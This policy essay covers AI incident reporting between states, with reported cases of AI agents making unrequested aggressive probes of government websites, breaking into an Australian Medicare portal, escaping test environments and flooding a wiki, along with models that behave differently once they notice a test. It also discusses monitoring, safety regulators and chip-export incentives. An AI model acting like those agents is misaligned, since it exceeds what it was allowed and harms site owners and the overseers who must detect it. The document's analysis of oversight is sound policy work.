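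The hotline was useful in the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was joining the war.

The hotline let leaders talk but didn't oblige them to report anything. A 1971 agreement required the two countries to report accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incidents that might set off a nuclear weapon. In 1987 they agreed to open risk reduction centres, staffed day and night.

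The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced the accident nearly three days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. The disaster led governments to adopt the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later. A state that has such an accident must tell the countries the accident might affect, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. It must then send further details, such as the likely cause and the size of the release.

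Four features of these agreements would matter for AI.

1. A shared definition. The convention covers releases that might cross a border and matter for safety in another state. An AI version could cover any event in which a system acts outside its operators' control and might harm people or computers abroad. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could. OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026) applies these labels to OpenAI's escaped models. A channel limited to actual harm would often be too late, but one that covered every hazard might be swamped. If one in ten million agent runs went wrong in a way worth reporting, a billion runs would produce 100 alerts.

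2. Staffed contact points. Under the convention, each country names an office that is available at all times. A line between leaders can fail when relations are bad. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Technical staff who exchange test messages every day would be likelier to answer.

3. Deadlines. The convention requires notice "forthwith" but sets no number of hours. An AI agent can attack many targets in an afternoon, so the first warning should go out within hours, even if it says only that something is wrong and where. The details can follow once investigators have them.

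4. Protection from misuse. The receiving country could exploit the security hole or use the confession as propaganda. The sender could also abuse the channel, by hacking a rival on purpose and then reporting an escaped agent. Alerts would need enough supporting evidence, such as activity logs, for the other side to check the story. The convention lets a state mark what it sends as confidential, and an AI agreement could do the same while banning any use of an alert to attack.

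Even under the nuclear reporting system, states don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and nobody can punish a state for silence. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that any accident had happened there. Fallout shows other countries that something has gone wrong, but an AI agent's traffic can look like an ordinary hacker's, so they would depend more on an honest report.

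### OpenAI's agents on government websites

A government can report only the incidents it knows about. On 17 June 2026, AI agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Education Department website, including one crude, failed attempt to get past its filters. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) describe this and similar activity in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, written for the independent laboratory Transluce. They believe the agents were looking up school statistics to answer a question from a public AI test, and that nobody had asked them to hack anything. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag that began with "oai".

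Transluce told the Education Department on 25 September, 100 days after the attempt. The department said it found no effect on its website. Cable and colleagues also found agents using aggressive methods on websites of the White House, the Justice Department and several states, but found no case where the agents obtained non-public information. Canada's national archive received 899 similar requests in May and June. Thirteen of them contained crude attacks, which apparently failed, but the researchers don't confidently attribute these to OpenAI.

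Also on 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken public information from two SEC websites and from the Commerce Department's Census Bureau. Accounts differ on who noticed first. Görgen credits Transluce and writes that OpenAI missed the intrusions. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the activity in its own review and that Transluce then supplied new details. Either way, the public learned of it months late. The White House announced the incident channel with China on the night of OpenAI's disclosure.

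The best-documented case is the break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal, because a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates in Australian time:

| Date | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent researching medical spending breaks into the portal | |
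| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 29 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator know | 9 |

Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, found the email in a daily check almost 36 hours after it arrived, and did not confirm the security hole until 15 September. OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a full account. It later said it should have shared its first findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

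The whole process took 92 days. If OpenAI had faced a one-day reporting deadline, and a staffed contact point had alerted the prime minister's office within another day, it would still have taken 56 days. OpenAI took 54 days to notice, so better monitoring inside the company would have helped more than faster reporting.

Warnings can spread quickly when someone is monitoring. On 29 July, Irregular, a firm that tests models for OpenAI, warned the company about a hacking exercise in which models had reached the open internet by mistake. OpenAI explains that the made-up name of their target happened to match a real website. Britain's AI Security Institute also investigated activity in its own tests and shared the details.

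Voluntary disclosure has been patchier. In early September researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised a reporting policy, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It published the policy on 16 September with six reports of worrying behaviour (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*), but Görgen notes that OpenAI left out the Australian break-in. In a letter, US Rep. Casar's office also asked whether OpenAI had told any government agency about an incident, because the company's earlier answer had named none.

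California's SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report either, because it covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and these agents hurt nobody.

If the agents had targeted a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might have seen thousands of probes from an American company's computers during a trade dispute. A message from the US government could have calmed them, but the government would have had no information to share.

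### Antitrust law, subpoenas and dismissals

American antitrust law makes some developers wary of sharing information with one another. Since 1890 it has banned agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay new products could count as one. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to such an agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

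The subscribers may struggle to prove an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that competitors do not break the law merely by behaving alike, and public calls for caution by several executives are weak evidence of a secret deal. But even a weak lawsuit can lead company lawyers to stop engineers from calling their counterparts.

Companies can share some safety information without an antitrust waiver. An engineer who warns a competitor that agents are escaping through a particular flaw doesn't restrict anyone's output. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law, and they could say the same about information on AI incidents and tests. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred such guidance to a formal exemption. An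 agreed pause is riskier for the companies, which would probably need a law permitting it or a government order requiring all of them to stop.

The FTC is compelling AI companies to disclose safety information. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that people at other companies had received similar demands, and that Anthropic expected it might face costs and changes to how it designs its models.

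Subpoenas can uncover what a company would rather hide, but they also give its staff a reason to write less down, because an honest report on a near miss may become evidence against their employer. Aviation has handled this problem well. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and passes on the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty, though crimes and accidents don't qualify. An AI regulator could offer developers similar protection for prompt reports and use subpoenas only for those that don't report.

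OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers raised the question of what employees may tell outsiders. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Korbak was told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The researchers fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement.

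Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing what the researchers sent. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks model weights or customers' data. But if safety staff have to guess which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, they will tell the evaluator less. Written rules on what staff may disclose would help both sides, particularly if a regulator approved them and employees could take a disputed concern directly to that regulator.

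### Would shared safety methods speed up rivals?

The case for sharing safety methods is that if either China or the United States lost control of an AI system, people in the other country could die. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests that the two countries compare methods for building test environments that models can't escape, and for testing models that behave differently once they notice a test. Neither exchange would require a treaty. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports these ideas from a discussion at the Brookings Institution in October.

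Rivals' openness has already helped one American company, Hugging Face. When OpenAI's agents attacked it, its staff tried to use closed American models in their defence, but the models' safeguards blocked them. Roytburg reports that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that they then turned to an open-weight model from China.

The case against sharing is that methods for controlling a model often also make it more useful. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's wishes, and it then helped turn erratic text generators into products that hundreds of millions of people use. A technique that keeps agents on task for a week would be good for safety and extremely valuable to a competitor. American officials might be especially reluctant to share now because their country's lead is small. China Daily cites an estimate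 by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3% on benchmark scores in October, down from 15% earlier in the year.

Some invented numbers show how the two effects compare. Suppose the United States has a 70% chance of building superintelligence first and China has a 30% chance. The American project has a 10% chance of losing control, and the Chinese project has a 20% chance. Sharing a safety method would cut the Chinese risk to 10% but raise China's chance of finishing first to 40%.

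| Outcome | Method kept secret | Method shared |
|---|---|---|
| The winner loses control | 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13% | 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 10% = 10% |
| China wins and keeps control | 0.3 × 80% = 24% | 0.4 × 90% = 36% |

Sharing the method lowers the chance of losing control by 3 percentage points and raises the chance of a controlled Chinese victory by 12 points. An American leader should therefore share it only if losing control would be more than four times as bad as a controlled Chinese victory. If the method did not speed China up, the chance of such a victory would rise only to 27%, and sharing would make sense as long as losing control was the worse outcome.

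There is a case for first sharing what makes AI safer without making it much more capable, such as secure test environments, monitoring methods and lessons from past incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings recommends "selective sharing", beginning with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thinks it is too early for arms control because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data, but he considers shared standards and guidelines realistic.

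The United States made a similar choice with Pakistan's nuclear weapons. After 2001 it reportedly spent about $100 million on equipment and training to help guard them. It withheld the electronic locks it uses on its own warheads, partly because they might have revealed how American weapons work. Pakistani officials feared that any locks they accepted would contain a hidden switch. A Chinese laboratory might suspect the same of American monitoring software, so the two countries would do better to exchange methods that each can inspect and rebuild.

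## National AI industries: when they undermine safety cooperation and when they support it

A government needs its own engineers to inspect and rebuild another country's safety methods, and most countries have very few who have worked on advanced AI. Countries usually get these engineers by developing a national AI industry, but that industry may also join the AI race and lobby against limits.

### What states build and why

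Ecosystem-building is a state's effort to grow its own AI industry, including chips, data centres, talent, companies and users. The largest economies pay for all of these. In 2022 the US Congress approved about $39 billion in grants for chip factories, and in 2024 China set up its third national chip fund, with about $47 billion. Governments with less money choose cheaper measures. India rents AI chips to its researchers and start-ups below the market price. Iceland, which has about 400,000 people, worked with OpenAI in 2023 to improve GPT-4's Icelandic.

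A small country that buys all its AI abroad sends money out every year and often loses its best programmers too. Foreign officials can also cut off its access, as Washington did in June 2026 when it barred customers outside the United States from Anthropic's best models. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) reports a warning from Lacina Koné, head of Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, that failing to invest would mean "a definite economic setback" and growing dependence on the United States and China. A country may also want its own AI industry to serve speakers of its language, since a commercial developer earns little from a language with a few hundred thousand speakers.

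Most of this work has nothing to do with superintelligence. A country can teach nurses to use a chatbot, or adapt an open-weight model for its courts, without training anything near the frontier. But even modest national models would run into the strictest proposed limits. The rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives these totals for two publicly funded models:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Under Scher and colleagues' agreement |
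|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION 7B (Singapore, 2023) | 7 billion | 980 billion | about 4 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland, 2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | about 6 × 10²⁴ | Banned without an exemption |

Under a low worldwide limit, Singapore would have needed American and Chinese inspectors to approve a model for Southeast Asian languages. That model is not dangerous, and it falls below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Governments that have paid for such models will therefore want any worldwide limit set well above them, or a quick way to get an exemption.

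### How a national industry gets in the way

More frontier developers mean more places to check. If n countries verify each other directly, they need n(n − 1) ÷ 2 bilateral arrangements, which is one for two countries and 45 for ten. A shared agency would reduce the 45 to ten, but each new country with a frontier developer would still have to let the inspectors in.

A government that has paid for a national champion also tends to protect it. In November 2023 the EU's three largest economies, France, Germany and Italy, asked it to replace binding rules for general-purpose models with company codes of conduct. France had a promising developer in Mistral, whose advisers included a former French digital minister, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. These two young companies had helped turn the three governments against binding rules, but the EU kept the rules.

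Releasing open-weight models can win a country political support as well as customers. A developer that trails the leaders gives up little by publishing its model, and foreign companies that build on it then have a reason to oppose rules against such releases. China has courted developing countries with open models, while American companies mostly sell closed ones. Roytburg reports that at the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan, a founding member of China's AI organisation WAICO, said that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan's worry is legitimate, because a country with no frontier developer is held back by restrictions and gets none of the profits, but the same argument would also apply to a release that turned out to be dangerous.

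### How it can help

Local experts find faults that foreign developers miss. Wiaterek and colleagues note that GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when a user asked in Zulu. A South African laboratory would be much more likely to look for this kind of fault than one in San Francisco, and any developer that sells in South Africa could use its findings.

Companies that want to export also have a stake in common standards, because every additional national test costs them money. At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, acknowledged that small states cannot dictate the rules for AI made elsewhere, but she thought they could still turn science into policy and test whether the policy works. dig.watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Teo compared this to setting the distance that aircraft must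 keep on a runway, which regulators do only after research and simulation. A state with no engineers would have to rely on another country's judgment about such rules.

Governments can also promote AI and impose duties in the same law. A South Korean act in force since January 2026 supports the country's AI industry and requires developers of the very largest models to assess and reduce their risks. Few if any Korean companies train models that large, so the duties have so far placed little burden on them. Governments can adopt such rules more easily before a national champion trains one than afterwards.

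### A game between two states

Access to AI can itself be a reward for accepting limits. Suppose that two states each choose whether to comply with a shared limit on training or to race past it. These are the payoffs for one of them:

| | Other state complies | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Racing pays 1 more whatever the other state does, so both race and get 1 each instead of 3.

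Now suppose that an agency pays a benefit b, such as cheap use of advanced models, only to states that comply. Complying beats racing against a complier if 3 + b > 4, and it beats racing against a racer if b > 1. Both conditions reduce to:

b > 1

With b = 1.5, a state that complies gets 4.5, rather than the 4 it would get by racing, if the other state complies, and 1.5 rather than 1 if the other state races. Complying is now the better choice whatever the other state does, so neither state has to trust the other.

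Some rewards also help a state that later breaks its promise. If shared chips raise the payoff from racing by d, the condition becomes:

b > 1 + d

A large reward can therefore work less well than a small one. Suppose racing is worth 1 without any reward. A shipment of training chips worth 2 to a party that complies will fail if it also raises the value of racing by 1.5, to 2.5. Access to a medical model worth only 1.3 will succeed if it raises the value of racing by 0.1, to 1.1.

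The model assumes that the agency always knows who complies. If it catches a secret racer with probability q, the racer keeps the benefit the rest of the time, and complying pays only if:

3 + b > 4 + d + (1 − q)b, or b > (1 + d) ÷ q

If d is 0.5 and there is a 50% chance of detection, b has to exceed 3, twice the threshold with perfect detection, so rewards can't replace inspectors.

The size of the payoff from racing matters even more. If the payoff from racing against a complier were 40 instead of 4, b would have to exceed 37, and no shipment of chips is worth that much to a government that expects to gain lasting dominance. Benefit sharing therefore works best on states that want AI mainly for growth, a group that includes most countries but perhaps not the two most important ones.

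The game also treats each state as a single player that chooses once. Real states contain ministries and companies with different aims, and a state can comply for years, collect the chips, and then leave. Someone also has to pay for b, and a rival that does so may count every chip it hands over as a loss to itself.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

A state that funds an AI industry also has to decide who will regulate it. The simplest choice is the body that already promotes the industry, because the experts work there. The United States tried giving one body both roles for nuclear power.

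The Atomic Energy Commission took over the American bomb programme in 1947. A 1954 law allowed private companies to own reactors and required the Commission both to encourage the new industry and to license it. The two jobs conflicted whenever there was bad news. In 1957 the Commission published an estimate that the worst plausible reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. By 1965 its researchers had studied larger reactors and estimated as many as 45,000 deaths. The Commission withheld that work until 1973. At hearings that began in 1972, engineers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted whether the emergency cooling systems would prevent a meltdown, and that managers had discouraged them from saying so.

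Congress abolished the Commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and another agency took over research and weapons.

The split did not immediately produce a tough regulator, partly because the new body inherited the old one's regulatory staff and habits. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the new regulator had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Later critics argued instead that a regulator has little reason to approve anything if it is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for electricity, and in 2024 Congress told the regulator not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily. Excessive caution does harm, but for superintelligence it is the better mistake, because a government can reverse a delay.

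Governments usually separate the regulation of an industry from its promotion only after people have died. Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the aviation regulator's duties in 1996, months after a crash in Florida killed 110 people. The United States broke up its offshore drilling agency after the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010. Until the year after the Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission is a more hopeful precedent, because Congress split it up before any American nuclear power station had suffered a major accident.

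The Super Intelligence Force is meant both to keep America in the lead in AI and to handle incidents at the companies that provide that lead. If one of those companies had to pause a training run for three months, the same officials would be accountable for both the safety risk and the delay.

### The IAEA's bargain and India's bomb

The IAEA has a dual mandate by design. Its statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure as far as it can that its help serves no military purpose. It does not license reactors, so it has less to lose from bad news than the Atomic Energy Commission did. It promotes atomic energy largely to attract members, who accept inspections in return.

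The bargain has worked when suppliers were prepared to withhold something. In the mid-1970s South Korea was secretly working towards a nuclear bomb and planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States and Canada made clear that it might lose the reactors and loans it wanted for its power industry. South Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and cancelled the French plant early the next year. It also depended on American troops for protection, so it had more at stake than reactors.

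India's nuclear program shows the risk of providing help before securing inspections. In 1956, a year before the IAEA was founded, Canada agreed to give India a research reactor. The United States supplied heavy water for it and trained Indian scientists. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier insisted on inspections. India's chief nuclear scientist, Homi Bhabha, argued against strict inspections while governments were drafting the IAEA's statute. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel and used it in a nuclear device that it exploded on 18 May 1974.

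The reactor was outside the IAEA's authority, so its inspectors had not missed anything. But the agency's promotional work did help India's case. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", and the IAEA had been holding expert meetings on using nuclear explosions for mining and digging canals. An agency with only a policing mandate would have had no reason to hold those meetings.

In the game's terms, India received a large d, and b did not depend on compliance. The supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common conditions for exports. In 1992 the group made inspection of all a buyer's nuclear facilities a condition of major sales to countries not recognised as nuclear-weapon states. But in 2008 it exempted India, which by then had more bombs and was a very attractive market. A country that is important enough can sometimes get the reward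 without meeting the condition.

Researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear programmes make countries more likely to pursue weapons. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries which received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller reported in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or get the bomb, partly because the programmes attracted foreign attention and made sanctions more damaging. Both findings can be true if help makes a country more able to cheat while dependence on suppliers makes it less willing to. Help with AI would probably add more to a country's ability to cheat than nuclear help does, because the chips that run a hospital's model can also train a new one, whereas making a bomb requires other facilities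 besides a power station.

### The Kyoto Vision

Current programmes mostly put investment first and safety later, if at all. In early October 2026, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science at a forum in Japan. According to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026), they promised researchers wider access to "SI" tools, data, computing power and experimental facilities. They also want to try new ways of funding research and to invest in young scientists. The signatories include Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but not India.

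These promises came with no safety duties. The closest is a pledge to uphold research integrity, including reproducibility, transparency and the recognition of negative results, according to EcoPortal's *EE. UU. y otros 16 países respaldan la Visión de Kioto* (2026). That pledge is meant to keep results reliable and doesn't address research that could harm people. The signatories hope that AI will make discoveries in a closed loop, planning an experiment, running it and using the result to plan the next. Such a laboratory could design a pathogen as well as a vaccine. The ministers could have promised that automated laboratories would screen orders for dangerous DNA, a precaution that many suppliers already take voluntarily.

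The investment is not binding either. *Don't be dazzled by fools' gold* (Curry, 2026) points out that the document is one page long, contains no specific commitments, and relies heavily on a longer American policy paper with openly nationalistic aims. A vague declaration does little harm, but 17 science ministers missed an easy opportunity to connect access with care.

### American chip exports

Signing the Kyoto Vision did not give Singapore and Indonesia easier access to chips. Six weeks later, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department added licence requirements for sales of advanced chips to both countries, and to Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. The department considers all five more likely than usual to let chips reach forbidden buyers. Foreign data centres that serve companies from countries such as China, Russia and Iran must now identify their end users, according to the Associated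 Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

The rule is meant to close a loophole in the ban on selling the most advanced US chips to China. A Chinese company could rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre and train a model over the internet. Officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, of diverting some of them to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a 132-page text that requires sellers and data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the new licences.

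These security duties cover who uses the chips, but not how carefully an approved customer trains a model. An American ally could buy a hundred thousand chips, test none of the models it trains, and still comply. The records would still be valuable to a future treaty agency, because a list of large data centres and their real customers is most of what a chip register needs. Senators have proposed that the Commerce Department also track the chips themselves.

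The Megaspeed affair also illustrates the Commerce Department's dual mandate to promote American exports and to decide which exports are too dangerous. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, the Associated Press reports. Trump said he understood both sides. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would also decide when to halt a model.

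China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new US rule, saying it departed from the consensus between the two countries' leaders (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The warning came days before Trump and Xi were due to meet (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026), but they still met and agreed on "minimum guardrails". In October, after the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, the ministry had similarly called the order discriminatory but, in the same statement, asked Washington to make good use of the AI dialogue (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

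So export controls have strained the talks without ending them. Their larger weakness is that they apply regardless of what China does about safety. In the game, a loss that a state suffers whether it races or complies doesn't affect its choice. Real controls hurt a racer more, since racing takes more chips, and they may well have slowed Chinese developers. But a Chinese company that accepted every test METR could devise still couldn't buy the best chips. Roytburg reports that looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September. The United States could therefore offer them in return for a limit on training, but it has not publicly done so. In May, it cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 without announcing any safety conditions.

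### China's safety association

China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), has both safety and development in its name. It debuted in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research centre under the industry ministry. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that its main job was to represent China in international discussions and that it also advised the government.

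As of June 2025, the association did not test models itself, and Chinese developers had no binding duties towards it. Some of its members did run tests, including tests of whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, but their quality was sometimes unclear. Singer and colleagues think the government supported the association mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions, while its immediate priority was economic growth. They suggest that the industry ministry's research centre, which otherwise helps to coordinate trade associations, may be involved to advocate for development.

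China had therefore increased its investment without using the association to impose duties on catastrophic risk. Still, the association gives influence to people who take such risks seriously, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former diplomat Fu Ying. It also gives foreign institutes a contact for comparing test methods. Because the association doesn't regulate anyone, its experts can discuss failures without having to defend their own decisions, but they can't promise that any company will change its behaviour.

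### Southeast Asia and Africa

Southeast Asia has a dedicated AI safety organisation, the ASEAN AI Safety Network, whose creation Malaysia led in 2025 while chairing the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The network is meant to build skills in each country and coordinate policy across the region. According to dig.watch, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned in New Delhi that standards have no effect unless an agency can enforce them, and that the region needs lasting institutions, money and political will. The network does not provide these enforcement powers, and its long-term funding was unsettled in February 2026.

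Investment in the region has come separately and much faster. Malaysia has become one of the world's busiest sites for new data centres, and the companies building them did not have to satisfy the network first. The November chip rule gives the network's members a reason to link investment to the network, because four of the five countries that now need extra licences belong to ASEAN. If the members kept a joint register of large chip clusters and let one another's inspectors check it, they could ask Washington for easier licences in return. Malaysia already says it will not let anyone use the country to evade export controls, and it is investigating whether companies sent chips on to other countries.

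African governments face the same choice with far less money. The Africa AI Council, which leaders endorsed in Kigali in April 2025, was set up to help countries build an AI industry. A month later, it had announced no safety duties, and Wiaterek and colleagues expected it to avoid heavy regulation. They cite an estimate that AI will add $2.9 trillion to African economies by 2030, which helps explain the council's priorities.

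They proposed that the Council first convene a temporary expert group to agree on an African position, then create a permanent task force on safety and security. The task force would check that AI models used in Africa met the region's standards and study how the risks differ there. Setting up AI governance country by country could take one or two years or more, so a shared team would be quicker and cheaper. It could also represent the continent abroad. Kenya was the only African founding member of the international network of safety institutes, and countries outside the network may never hear about risks its members discuss privately.

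Rich countries and companies could help directly. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank argued in New Delhi that developing countries need training early enough to build safety into their systems from the start. He described exercises in which poorer countries work with large technology companies to practise attacking and defending AI systems. In the game's terms, this training is close to an ideal reward, because it is worth a lot to a country without these skills and does little to help anyone train a frontier model.

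### Reducing the conflict

The body that can stop a training run should be separate from the one that promotes the industry. It needs its own budget and technical staff, and a head whom the industry minister cannot dismiss. It also needs a legal right to the promoting body's data, or it will know less than the people it oversees. The American nuclear regulator's record after 1974 suggests that a new name is not enough, and that the staff also need some independence from the industry.

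A small country may have only twenty people who can evaluate an advanced model. Dividing them between two agencies could leave both too weak to be useful. Such countries would do better to promote their AI industries nationally and pool their testing in a regional body, as Wiaterek and colleagues propose for Africa. The regional testers would also be harder for any one government to pressure.

Governments could pay for the testers out of what they already spend on AI. A state that invested $1 billion and set aside 3% would have $30 million, enough to employ a hundred specialists for a year at $300,000 each, including equipment. If the law fixed the share, safety work would grow with the industry.

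When access is conditional, inspections have to be in place before delivery, as Canada's reactor shows, and the supplier should prefer benefits it can withdraw. A buyer keeps delivered chips for good, but the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer within minutes and can see roughly how much computing the customer uses. The remote access that Washington restricted in November is therefore the easiest kind to make conditional. For instance, a Chinese company might be allowed to rent American chips in Singapore if it accepted a cap on each training run and let an independent inspector check compliance. American officials would object that even capped runs help a rival, and they would be right unless the cap were low enough to keep d small.

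Someone other than the supplier should judge whether a country has complied. If the United States alone decided, Pakistan and others would suspect that it was using safety as a pretext to protect its companies. If no one could overrule a favourable judgement, important customers would get exemptions like India's. A panel of technical staff from several countries, with published criteria and a right of appeal, would reduce both problems.

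The offer will also lose value. American chips are a strong incentive only as long as China cannot make comparable ones. Each new restriction gives Huawei more customers and Beijing more reason to subsidise it. Once Chinese factories can supply Chinese developers, b will be close to zero for China, the country whose compliance matters most to Washington.
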